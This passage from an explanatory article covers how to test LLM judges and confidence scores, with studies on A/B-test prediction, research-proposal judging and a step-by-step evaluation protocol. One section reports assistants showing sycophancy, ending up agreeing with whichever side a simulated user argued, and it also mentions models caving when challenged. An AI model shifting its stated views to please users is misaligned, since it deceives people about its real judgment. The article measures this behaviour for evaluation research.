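The number of labels a panel needs depends on the task. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which reply follows the instructions, raising the number of labels for fitting from 20 to 300 cut the error of the simpler methods from 0.229 to 0.186. On Arena100K, a set of people's choices between chatbot replies, raising it from 50 to 400 cut the error only from 0.238 to 0.232. Giving every pair a probability of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25, so these judges' outputs on Arena100K contained little information to calibrate.

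Those counts cover only the labels used for fitting. The researchers used another 200 to 600 labels per dataset to choose the judges and the method. For a moderate number of labels, they suggest using a quarter to rank the judges, half to fit the candidate methods and a quarter to choose among those methods. A tester with 400 labels would split them 100, 200 and 100, and would need further cases for a final test.

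### Stable verdicts can be wrong

Repeating a judgment shows only that the verdict is stable, so it can't replace an answer key. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this on a question that looks like a matter of taste but has a measurable answer: which of two versions of a web page will do better with customers. The answers came from A/B tests, in which a site shows each version to a random share of its visitors and compares the results. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times per test, with the order of the images balanced.

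In a held-out set of 109 tests, the votes were unanimous 33 times. An earlier run, with a different panel size and different background information, had already produced verdicts on 31 of those tests, and all 31 matched. Of the 33 unanimous verdicts, 25 were right, or 75.8%. That sounds respectable, but the new version of the page had won 31 of the 33 tests, so always choosing it would have been right 93.9% of the time. Given how often the judge chose each version, chance alone would produce 78.0% agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of

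(0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10

The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time. It also missed both tests that the old version had won.

The sample is too small to show that unanimous verdicts are worthless. Under the study's plan, which called for about 140 of them, the result counts as inconclusive. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions, so this result runs against the company's interest. The paper's more favorable result needs more caution. Verdicts with at least 80% of the votes had a kappa of 0.31 on tests with a statistically significant winner, but the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.56, and 80% was one of four thresholds that the company tried on the same data.

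Such stable errors probably occur because the judges share ideas about what makes a good web page. Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.21 and 0.18, respectively, with the real outcomes. Fifteen professionals with at least two years' experience of A/B tests showed the same pattern when they judged 50 pairs of pages. Their average kappa with one another was 0.53, but their kappa with the outcomes was −0.03.

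Even the labels seem to reflect these ideas. Of 336 recorded winners, 148 came from tests without a statistically significant result, and the judge agreed with these doubtful labels more often than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suggests that the people who compiled the catalog and the judge had absorbed the same folk wisdom. A tester who didn't check the labels would have mistaken that agreement for skill on the judge's part.

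### Judging research proposals

Some judgments have no later outcome to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals, and at first their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, counting only revised judgments with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 proposal pairs whose scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

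Claude Fable 5 matched the labels on 60% of pairs, narrowly better than chance. No other model clearly beat chance, and the lowest score was about 41%.

Two biases help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the scoring guide's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

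Expert labels are an imperfect standard too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. About a fifth of the disagreements came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which more time might not resolve. If experts support the labels only 77% of the time, a tester can't use those labels to confirm that a judge's verdicts are sound 95% of the time.

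### Opinions that follow the argument

A verdict that is stable across samples can also change as soon as someone argues against it. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, free will, cash benefits and vaccine safety. Another model played a user who, in separate five-turn conversations, supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. An LLM judge then classified the assistant's last reply. If the assistant sided with both the supporter and the opponent, its position depended on the user.

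The simulated user either pressed for the assistant's opinion or argued a case without asking for one. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% with direct questions and 79% with sustained argument. Many assistants that appeared to have an opinion when asked directly ended up agreeing with whichever side the user argued.

An assistant that moves toward a false claim about vaccine safety is making an error. Changing position on abortion or free will isn't wrong in itself, but if the assistant ends up on both sides, users have no reason to treat either reply as its considered judgment. Arguing each side in a separate conversation reveals this, because a single conversation can't show whether the assistant is giving its own opinion or agreeing with the user. An LLM classified the replies, so the exact rates also depend on how it judged them.

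### A test protocol

These steps apply to any of the scores, except where they mention a particular method.

1. Settle what counts as a right answer, and check a sample of the labels. Almost half of the recorded winners in Dooskin's catalog were doubtful, and Ding found GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. If people supply the labels, measure how often they agree, since the models' scores can't be validated beyond that level.

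2. Choose the use and count the model's errors. For a second attempt, fewer than six errors means that even a perfect method can't pass a significance test, as in Sethi's maths experiment. Use harder questions, or more of them.

3. Take the labelled cases from the same source as the questions the model will face, and keep some for a final test. Unanimous verdicts had a kappa of 0.35 in the data Dooskin first examined and −0.10 in the held-out set. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* likewise holds only for labelled items from the same source.

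4. Fix the model version, the prompt and the permitted length of replies. In *Room to Reconsider*, longer replies more than tripled the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected on MMLU. Gupta and colleagues shifted a small model's cave rate by 19 points mainly by moving the instruction about answer format.

5. Shuffle the options between samples, or swap the two drafts. After Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept its majority answer on only 35% of questions.

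6. Record a panel's votes before its members see one another's answers. In Shu's experiment, one round of debate made 95% of verdicts unanimous and left accuracy almost unchanged.

7. Challenge wrong answers as well as right ones, and count those that change to a different wrong answer. A low cave rate alone proves little, since steering stopped Qwen3-4B from caving but also nearly stopped it from correcting mistakes. Presenting a counter-argument side by side with the original answer, in a new session, loses fewer right answers than sending it as a follow-up.

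8. For opinions and judgments of quality, argue each side in a separate conversation and see whether the verdict follows the argument, as it often did in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues.

9. Compare the score with simpler ones at the same number of calls. Misleading hints ranked answers worse on average than plain repeated sampling in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. Include a rule that always gives the most common label, because that rule beat Dooskin's unanimous judge.

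10. Report the AUROC, the error rate among kept answers at several thresholds and how often the score triggers an action. Calibration error alone can be perfect for a score that is the same for every answer. Then read the errors with the highest scores, such as the 29 MNLI items on which all nine of Kohli's judges chose the same wrong label.

11. Repeat the test when the model, the task or the users change. Sicilia and colleagues' correction for user suggestions gained 11 points of Brier skill score when the suggestions were always right, and less than one point when they were always wrong.
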